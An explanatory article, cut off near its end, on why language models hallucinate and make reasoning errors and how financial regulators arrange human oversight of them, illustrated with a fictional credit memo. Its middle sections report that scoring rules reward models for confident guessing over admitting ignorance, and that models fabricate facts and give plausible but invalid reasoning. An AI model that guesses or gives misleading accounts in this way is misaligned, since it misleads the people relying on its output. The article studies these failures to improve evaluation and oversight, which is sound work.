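# When generative AI outputs still need human checking, and how financial regulators arrange it

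## What hallucination, reasoning errors and human oversight are

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code in response to a request. People now use large language models, the kind that produces text, to draft letters, research summaries and bank documents, and some of the output is false or badly argued. Human oversight means that people check the output or keep the power to correct or stop the system. The amount of oversight a use needs depends on how often the model makes errors and on the consequences of missing them.

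### Three faults in a credit memo

When a company asks its bank for a loan, the bank's staff write a credit memo before deciding. The memo covers, in a few pages, what the company does, how its finances stand and whether it is likely to repay. In this example, a language model drafts the memo on a packaging maker from the company's annual accounts. The company and its figures are fictional.

| € million | 2024 | 2025 |
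|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Operating profit | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Interest paid | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Bank debt | 17 | 21 |

The draft reads well and most of it is right. Three sentences are wrong:

- The memo mentions a ten-year supply contract with a supermarket chain. There is no such contract in the accounts, and the company has never had one.
- Bank debt is €12 million in the memo and €21 million in the accounts.
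- The memo concludes that because sales rose by 5%, the company can carry its interest payments more easily than a year ago. Sales did rise by 5%. But a company pays interest out of profit, and operating profit covered interest six times over in 2024 (6.0 / 1.0) and only four times in 2025 (5.0 / 1.25). Its position got worse.

Banks already use models in roughly this way. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a global standard setter for financial regulation, published draft guidance on AI that describes a tool built by a medium-sized regional bank. The tool extracts figures from financial documents and writes the narrative part of loan proposals for smaller businesses. It cut the time needed for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes, and in tests it did as well as manual review at spotting inconsistent data and possible fraud. It extracted financial data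 with "over 80% accuracy", so many figures could still be wrong, like the debt figure above. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, let ten banks test generative AI in a controlled setting for uses including credit risk management. HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) names hallucination as a common challenge in adopting the technology.

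### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent, plausible output that is false or that has no support in the source the model was meant to use. The supply contract and the debt figure are both examples. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes the two standards in this definition. Faithfulness is consistency with a given source, and factuality is agreement with the real world. An output can meet one standard and fail the other. If the packaging company really had a supermarket contract that its accounts left out, the sentence about it would be true but unfaithful. If the company had hidden some of its borrowing from its accountants, a memo with the €21 million figure would be faithful but false.

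Researchers also sort hallucinations by how they relate to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as the debt figure does. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor refutes, like the contract. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), contradictions are often easier to detect because a comparison with the source can expose them, while additions often require outside knowledge. Whoever checks the memo can compare the debt figure with the balance sheet, but has to call the company to verify the contract.

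Researchers don't agree on what counts as hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for measuring hallucination, redefines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and argues against equating hallucination with factual error. Under this definition, a statement that matches the training data but has become wrong because the world changed is outdated, not hallucinated. The choice of definition directly affects published error rates because it "directly shapes what a benchmark measures" (*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, 2026).

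*The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), a paper on language models for financial work, measures hallucination by splitting an answer into short claims and comparing each with the documents that the system retrieved. A claim can be supported, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous, and the contradicted and unsupported ones count as hallucinations. If the credit memo held 40 claims and only the debt figure and the contract counted as hallucinations, its hallucination rate would be 5%. The contract would still count if it turned out to exist, because the method checks claims only against the retrieved documents.

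The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "confabulation" instead of "hallucination" for false content that a system presents with confidence. It notes the objection that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. "Confabulation" has a similar problem, because psychiatrists use the word for patients who fill gaps in their memory. NIST's term also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something the model wrote earlier in the same context.

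A reasoning error is a conclusion that does not follow from its premises, even if every stated fact is right. The memo's conclusion about interest payments is one, and a reviewer who checked each number in that sentence against the accounts would find nothing wrong. Some researchers also class reasoning errors as hallucinations. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) counts a breach of logical consistency within a response as a failure of faithfulness. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, lists ten types to look for in summaries of financial texts. Three of them, "detail fabrication", "numerical error" and "unsupported inference", cover all of the memo's faults. Separate names are still useful in practice because the faults need different checks. A reviewer can find the wrong debt figure by looking it up, but has to redo the analysis to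 find the bad conclusion, and a person or program that is good at lookups may be poor at analysis.

### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next token in a text is. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a short group of digits. To produce the memo, the software first turns the request and the accounts into tokens. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually from among the most likely, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text. A two-page memo takes more than a thousand repetitions.

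When the draft has got as far as "Bank debt stands at €", the model assigns a high probability to "21" because the accounts are part of the text so far. It assigns a small probability to "12" and to every other number that could plausibly stand there. The chosen token is likely to match the accounts, but nothing in the procedure requires it to. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of figures. If a memo repeats 40 figures from the accounts, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67%. About one such memo in three would therefore contain a wrong figure.

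The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token in enormous amounts of text. After each batch of predictions, they adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the tokens that actually came next more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but is not much use as an assistant. In post-training, which covers everything developers do to the model afterwards, they train it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or automated graders score them, and developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

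A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further, largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write out intermediate working before its final answer. Most leading models in 2026 are reasoning models. For the credit memo, the working might include dividing profit by interest for each year, which would probably overturn the conclusion about easier payments. Extra working is less useful for checking the contract. It may lead the model back to the accounts, which don't mention a contract, but it cannot establish what the company has signed. When OpenAI published *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), it reported that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, "especially when reasoning", but still did so.

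Fluent, detailed prose is some evidence that a human analyst knows the subject, since someone who had never opened the accounts would struggle to write a convincing memo about them. It is not the same evidence when a language model writes it. The false sentence about the supermarket contract is as well spelled and assured as the true sentences around it. OpenAI explains that pretraining text has no labels for true and false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. Mistakes in spelling and matching brackets disappear as models grow because these follow consistent patterns, but arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts follow no pattern, and the model can get them wrong in perfectly good prose. The review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) likewise says that the training objective favours coherent and fitting text over accurate text. Post-training reduces the problem without removing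 it.

Asking the model to explain its answer is not a reliable check. NIST warns that models sometimes give logical steps for a wrong answer, and that made-up logic or citations can lead people to trust the output more. If the bank's analyst asks why interest payments have become easier, the model may well give a plausible explanation about growing sales, even if the payments have not become easier.

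### Verification, oversight and who answers for the loan

Verification means confirming that an output is correct without relying on the model's own statements, so asking the model whether it is sure does not count. For the memo, verification means comparing the debt figure with the balance sheet, asking the company for a copy of the contract, and recalculating how many times profit covers interest. A short program, rather than a person, could do the comparison and the calculation.

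Human oversight includes verifying outputs, but also the power to reject a memo, restrict what the tool may do or switch it off. The FSB draft calls oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and contrasts this with oversight in name only. In practice, oversight ranges from a person approving every output to a person watching a system that runs by itself. As an example near the strict end, the draft describes a financial institution that uses a language model to retrieve and summarise documents such as prospectuses. Employees test whether the summaries are faithful to the originals, and the institution then keeps the tool but requires a person to review every output for accuracy before it circulates, even internally.

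People want a human involved to catch errors and to make sure that somebody answers for the decision, but they often don't separate the two. If a credit officer has five minutes for each memo and signs them all, the bank will know who approved the €12 million loan to the packaging company if it later defaults, but it will still have made the loan. A program that compares every number in every memo with the accounts would catch the wrong debt figure, but a supervisor couldn't call it in to explain why the bank made the loan.

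Catching errors and ensuring accountability have different tests of success. Error-catching is measured by the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer or an automated check detects. For accountability, the firm must be able to name the person responsible, and that person must have had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. To support accountability, the FSB draft says firms should document which staff are responsible at each stage of a system's life. It adds that even where machines do most of the monitoring, "financial institutions and individuals retain ultimate accountability".

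A bank that adds a signature to its process can easily believe that it has achieved both things. The same draft lists the assumption that human involvement makes oversight effective among the misconceptions that weaken it. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026), a May article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that some regulators go further and consider human checks on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to allocate responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before the technology arrived.

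The FSB published its final guidance in October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the guidance calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear triggers for when AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, must seek human approval. The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" because, it said, agents "do not reason like humans". The comparison was also a poor fit for accountability, because a bank can discipline or dismiss an employee over a bad loan, but those penalties mean little for software.

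### Why finance is a useful case

The cost of an error in finance can be calculated. Debt of €12 million is 2.4 times the packaging company's annual operating profit, while debt of €21 million is 4.2 times. A bank that wrongly believed the lower figure might lend too much or charge too little for the risk.

Banks also had a system for questioning credit decisions long before language models existed. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, first issued its credit risk principles in 2000. The current version, *Principles for the Management of Credit Risk* (2025), guides supervisors in judging, among other things, whether a bank has a sound process for granting credit and adequate controls over the risk. Banks keep loan files for auditors, and named people approve the loans. When a model takes over the drafting, it is therefore fairly clear whose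 work has changed and who is still accountable for the result.

The harm an error could do also varies widely within a single bank. Regulators use the term materiality for how much an error in a given use could harm customers, the firm or the financial system. A wrong number in a summary of an internal meeting may do no harm, while the same mistake in a credit memo can lead to millions in losses.

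Some AI outputs in finance are harder to check than others. Figures can be checked against accounts, but the FSB draft acknowledges that a summary may have no "ground truth", a verified correct version to compare it with. Judgements about a borrower are harder still to check. A loan based on the memo's conclusion about interest might take years to go bad. If it never does, nobody would have reason to reopen the file and find the mistake.

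## Why language models state falsehoods fluently

In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a research scientist at OpenAI, and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it made up three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

The example comes from the OpenAI paper on hallucination by Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to two stages of a model's development. Pretraining produces a model that makes up facts it has not learned, even if the training text contains no errors. Post-training could teach the model to decline questions about those facts, but the tests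 that developers use to compare models reward guessing. The claim about pretraining is a theorem with simplifying assumptions, while the claim about tests is an argument about incentives and is harder to confirm.

### From judging statements to writing them

If a model wrote only true statements about birthdays, we could sort true birthdays from false ones by checking which statements it was likely to write. So if the training text gives no basis for sorting true statements from false ones, the model will also write false statements, unless it gives no answer or only repeats statements from that text.

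Kalai and colleagues make this precise with an imaginary test. They divide all plausible texts of some kind into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. For half of the test items, an examiner draws valid texts from the source of the training data. For the other half, the examiner picks errors at random, all with the same chance. The examiner then looks up the probability that the language model gives each text, and counts the text as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|. For any model and any error-free source:

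error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates belongs to E.
- The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the examiner's procedure gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the gap between how often the model generates texts from this group and how often the training source does.

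As an invented example, suppose the only possible texts are sentences giving the birthday of one of 1,000 people, and the source mentions each person equally often. The model has memorised the 800 birthdays in its training data. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 1,000 true sentences and 364,000 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. Each memorised sentence has a probability of 1 in 1,000, far above the threshold of 1 in 364,000. Each sentence about the other 200 people has a probability of 1 in 365,000, just below the threshold, so the examiner wrongly rejects 200 true sentences. These make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%. The model and the source both devote 80% of their output to the memorised sentences, so δ is zero. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 19.7%. The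 actual rate is 19.9%, because the model writes about one of the 200 people a fifth of the time and picks the wrong date in 364 of 365 cases.

The proof deals separately with texts above and below the threshold. A false text above it makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much, which is the source of the factor of two. Below the threshold, the examiner is wrong only about the valid texts. In the example, texts below the threshold make up 20% of the source's output, and of a calibrated model's output too. At most 1,000 of those texts are true, each with a probability of at most 1 in 364,000, so true statements can fill only about 0.3 of the 20 percentage points, and the rest must be false.

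### Why calibration matters

The result depends on δ being small. In the everyday sense, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The theorem needs only a weak form of calibration, at a single threshold. Calibration does not require knowledge. A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days.

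Some models never make an error, which is consistent with the theorem because their δ is large enough to cancel the bound. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, gives the example of a model that outputs only "I don't know". Its error rate is zero, but its one sentence is rare in the training source, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to about zero. A model that only repeated the 800 birthdays it had read would also make no errors. Those sentences would be all of its output but make up only 80% of the source, so δ would be 20%, enough to cancel the bound.

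Pretraining works against both escapes. Its objective, the cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log(probability) over the source texts, using the probability the model assigned to each text. A model that assigns almost no probability to a true sentence therefore incurs a large loss when that sentence appears. Kalai and colleagues show that multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaling the total to 1, initially changes the loss at a rate of exactly δ. So if δ is not zero, a slight adjustment would lower the loss, and an effective training process should find it. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

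OpenAI attributes the errors to the goal of matching the distribution of the training text. A different architecture with the same goal would face the same bound. The argument does not depend on the model writing one token at a time, and OpenAI points out that people also produce one word at a time.

### Facts that appear only once

The singleton rate provides a way to estimate how many birthdays a training set lacks, which nobody can count directly. It is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose that of ten sentences giving birthdays, six give Einstein's, two give another physicist's, and two give the birthdays of different people who are each mentioned only once. The singleton rate is then 2/10. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that had occurred only once to estimate the chance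 that the next one would be new.

For arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer and no pattern helps to find it, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18.9%. With a million examples, this minimum drops to 7.7% because the term with N grows to nearly 12 percentage points. The bound is close to the best possible for large N, since a known calibrated learning method would have an error rate of no more than about 20% in the billion-example case. This is the basis for the rule of thumb that if a fifth of birthday facts appear once in training, a base model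 (one that has only been pretrained) will get roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The learning method in the proof memorises every fact in its training data, including those that appear only once (singletons), and errs only on facts that never appear there. The number of singletons gives an estimate of how many facts are missing.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know". The newer theorem allows for training text with many "I don't know" answers, and the bound still holds. A calibrated model says "I don't know" to a question as often as the writers of its training text did, but that text cannot show which facts are missing from the model's own training.

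The theory explains why models rarely get national capitals wrong, because capitals appear often in training text. The debt of a mid-sized packaging company may appear in only one filing, so a base model would probably invent a plausible figure if it drafted a credit memo without the company's accounts.

Invented references fit the singleton result less well. Publishers, authors and other papers usually mention a publication many times, so the singleton rate should be low, yet made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but the theory can't predict which well-documented facts a network will store badly. Their letter-counting example is clearer. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when OpenAI asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the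 word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out first and counts one D. Errors also come from falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike anything in it, and problems that are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key.

### Why post-training does not remove the problem

Post-training trains the model for goals other than matching its training text, so δ need not stay small and the bound no longer guarantees errors. In a talk on the OpenAI paper, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

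Kalai and colleagues attribute these falsehoods to the way developers score models. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. Answering "I don't know" scores the same as a false answer, so guessing can only help. For example, a birthday guessed at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

OpenAI examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine include SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields. The exception, WildBench, uses language models to mark answers out of ten. They are instructed to give 5 or 6 to a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't meaningfully help the user.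 "I don't know" could therefore easily score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

Benchmark scores affect models because developers use them to choose training data, architectures and algorithms. Methods that reduce hallucination often reduce accuracy too, so they look like a step backwards. This account of the incentives is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much of today's hallucination they cause. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026), an explainer for general readers, gives another possible cause, the human preferences that developers use in post-training. If the people who rate answers prefer a confident reply to an admission of ignorance, the model will learn to give one, however benchmarks are scored.

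### A price for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to take points off for errors and to tell the model how many. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If a model has probability c of being right, its expected score from answering is c − (1−c) × t/(1−t), which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

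For a model that is 60% sure, the rule works out as follows.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

At t = 0.75 the expected score is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty at this threshold as 2; the *Nature* version has 3.) Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

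OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much ordinary grading can leave out. The table gives the published rates and each model's hypothetical score per 100 questions under three penalties.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Score, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
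| Score, wrong answers cost 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score, wrong answers cost 3 | −56 | −201 |

OpenAI notes that the older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as gpt-5-thinking-mini. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, against 24% for o4-mini. But gpt-5-thinking-mini still answered too often and would have scored below zero under either penalty, while a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero. Neither model was told of a penalty, however, and both might have behaved differently if they had been.

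That is why Kalai and colleagues put the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. When they repeated the comparison with the rule stated, the newer model overtook o4-mini on accuracy too. Apparently it had been withholding answers that had a fair chance of being right, and it gave them once the prompt made clear that wrong answers carried no penalty.

They also gave SimpleQA to four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each took the test with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. The other three models also lost accuracy, so a developer who judged by accuracy would have dropped the safeguard. When the prompt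 stated a rule equivalent to losing a point for each error, the safeguard improved every model's score.

The safeguard also improved every score when there was no penalty, but that comparison is less convincing because Kalai and colleagues changed the safeguard for those runs so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Even when told the rule, the models followed it poorly. With penalties equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. The experiment changed only the models' instructions, so it does not show how a model would behave after training under such a rule.

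Some developers and testers now count wrong answers separately. According to Horokh and Rizzo, in 2026 Anthropic used an evaluation that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under this rule, a model gains by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues consider such scoring arguably better than ordinary grading but unsuitable as a general standard, because the harm from an error varies so much. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reports a hallucination rate alongside accuracy for its factual test, AA-Omniscience. This exposes guessing, but a model that guesses heavily can still rank first on other measures. Live in the Future reported that in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index with a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.7.

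Kalai and colleagues argue that a few hallucination benchmarks of this kind cannot outweigh the many popular ones that reward guessing, and that the popular ones should adopt open rubrics themselves. They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing otherwise. A bank is better placed than most users to address this, because it writes the standing instructions for its own tools. It could tell the memo-drafting model that a wrong debt figure is far worse than a blank, although the experiment suggests that this instruction alone would not be enough.

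### A switch inside the model

In 2025 Anthropic examined the inner workings of one model and found a pathway that produces "I don't know" and is on by default. According to Naru News, a signal that marks a name as known switches this pathway off. With unfamiliar names, the signal did not fire and the model declined to answer. When a name was familiar but the model did not have the answer, the signal could still fire, and the model made something up.

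This suggests that the risk is greatest where a model has partial knowledge. When asked about a company it has never come across, a model may answer that it doesn't know. But a question about a well-known supermarket chain's contract with an obscure supplier contains a familiar name, which could be enough to switch off that refusal. OpenAI makes a similar point about languages. A small model that knows no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

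The finding also fits the two-stage account fairly well. There is no particular reason for a base model to refuse questions by default, so the refusal pathway probably comes from post-training. The failure Anthropic found is that this pathway switches off too readily. OpenAI cites earlier work showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is right, so models may already have part of what they need to abstain. None of this shows that benchmark incentives cause the pathway to switch off so readily, and the mechanism may work differently in other models.

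### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala's title suggests that hallucination is inevitable, and several other researchers and journalists have said the same. OpenAI disagrees and offers a simple counterexample. A program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator could give the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because its output would look nothing like ordinary text. The theorem shows that errors are unavoidable for a model that closely matches its training distribution when important facts are missing from its training data. It doesn't apply to a model that has learned to abstain.

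OpenAI also doubts that better models will know everything. Some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of a person who never made it public. Web search helps with facts that are online, but when a search finds nothing, ordinary grading still rewards a guess.

The database program avoids all errors, but it is useless for almost everything people want from a language model. OpenAI cites theoretical work on this trade-off by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data either produces some invalid output or fails to cover the full range of valid output.

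Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's original framework to prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Extra training data does not prevent this as long as the model keeps innovating. One of Kalai and Vempala's earlier bounds had weakened as the training set grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem.

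This is compatible with OpenAI's position, although it sounds like a rebuttal. A model that answers "I don't know" is not innovating if that phrase appears in its training data, and neither is the database program when it repeats a stored fact. Das and Srivastava show that poor calibration does not in itself protect a model from stating falsehoods, because in their framework a model is safe only if it says nothing new.

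How much this matters in practice depends on the framework's assumptions. The framework defines a fact as whatever the training source can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. It also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be facts, which is reasonable for birthdays but much less so for anything a model can work out. For example, the packaging company's accounts do not state how many times operating profit covered interest in 2025, but dividing one figure in them by another gives four, not seven. Das and Srivastava argue that adding prompts or errors in the training data would leave their conclusions unchanged or strengthen them, but this does not address statements that a model can derive.

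So this mathematics doesn't force a finished model to hallucinate at any particular rate. By November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that this was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. A model can evidently hold back most of its bad guesses and still answer a good share of hard questions, but it leaves a gap each time it declines to answer. A drafting tool that only copied figures from the accounts would never invent a supply contract, but an analyst at the bank would still have to write most of the memo.

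## How reasoning fails, and what recent models have overcome

*Testing the cognitive limits of large language models* (Perez-Cruz and Shin, 2024) describes a test of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Perez-Cruz and Shin, who worked at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, gave the model a well-known logic puzzle and then the same puzzle with different names and months. GPT-4 solved the original every time but never reasoned correctly through the altered version. Models have since improved enormously, but the test is still a good introduction to how a model can give a right answer for a bad reason.

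### Cheryl's birthday

Cheryl tells her friends Albert and Bernard that her birthday is one of ten dates.

| Month | Possible days |
|---|---|
| May | 15, 16, 19 |
| June | 17, 18 |
| July | 14, 16 |
| August | 14, 15, 17 |

She tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says that he doesn't know the birthday, but is sure Bernard doesn't know it either. Bernard replies that he now knows it. Albert then says that he knows it too. Three eliminations give the answer:

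1. The days 18 and 19 each appear only once, so Bernard would have known the birthday immediately if Cheryl had told him either. Albert is sure that she didn't, so his month can't be May or June. That leaves 14 and 16 July and 14, 15 and 17 August.
2. Bernard can now name the date. If his day were 14, he would still be choosing between July and August, so it isn't 14. That leaves 16 July and 15 and 17 August.
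3. Albert can now name the date too. If his month were August, he would still have two dates to choose from. The birthday is 16 July.

The puzzle went viral in 2015 and has its own Wikipedia page, so the solution was very probably in GPT-4's training data. In three runs with the original text, GPT-4 explained the solution correctly each time, in different words. Perez-Cruz and Shin then renamed the characters Jonnie, John and Jon, and replaced the four months with October, January, April and December while keeping the days, so the correct answer became 16 April.

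GPT-4's reasoning failed in all three runs of this version. In the first, it referred to May and June, which were no longer in the puzzle. It ruled out 19 October and both January dates but not the other October dates, and answered 17 December. The second run made similar mistakes and also ended on a wrong date. The third reached the correct date, 16 April, without a valid argument, so anyone who marked only the final date would have counted it as a success.

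Perez-Cruz and Shin advised central banks to be cautious about using language models in economic analysis that demands rigorous reasoning. They did not extend this caution to machine learning in general, and noted the progress central banks had made with it in managing data, analysing the economy and supervising banks.

Six runs of one model are weak evidence. If the wording made no difference and three of the six runs were going to fail anyway, the chance of all three failures falling on the altered version would be 1 in 20. Counting only the two wrong dates, the chance is 1 in 5. The new names are also easier to mix up than the old ones, so the change was not purely cosmetic. According to the online annex to *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*, the two researchers did not try asking GPT-4 to work step by step or vary the setting that controls randomness. They considered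 such help irrelevant because they wanted to know whether the model could produce a reliable argument by itself. That was a fair question in 2024, but today's reasoning models work step by step without being asked.

The bulletin also predicted that later models would soon solve the puzzle, because its correct analysis would be in their training text. A new model's success on Jonnie's birthday would therefore be little evidence of reasoning ability, so researchers needed ways to generate many new variants.

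### Kiwis, disks and boats

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school maths questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also made the questions longer, and in one variant added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one such question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

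The table gives the percentage of right answers for four of the 25 models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that models were matching questions to solution patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Replacing the names and numbers in the questions gave only weak evidence of this for the better models, since GPT-4o's scores barely changed. Critics also objected to the statistical test used for this comparison, and the researchers conceded that the differences would not be significant under the critics' assumptions. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered scores much more. In one question, a customer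 buys school supplies at today's prices, and the text mentions that prices were 10% cheaper last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Some of the other clauses are weaker tests, because a person who mentions that five kiwis were small may well mean that they don't count.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same Apple researchers, tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell almost to zero at around eight disks. Near that point the models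 also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

The paper attracted wide press coverage and a quick reply. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that the Claude Opus model largely wrote, made three main objections:

- Long solutions run into limits on output length, and models sometimes stop early and say so.
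- In another puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river, the Apple team had included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three. These have no solution, yet the team counted them as failures.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials.

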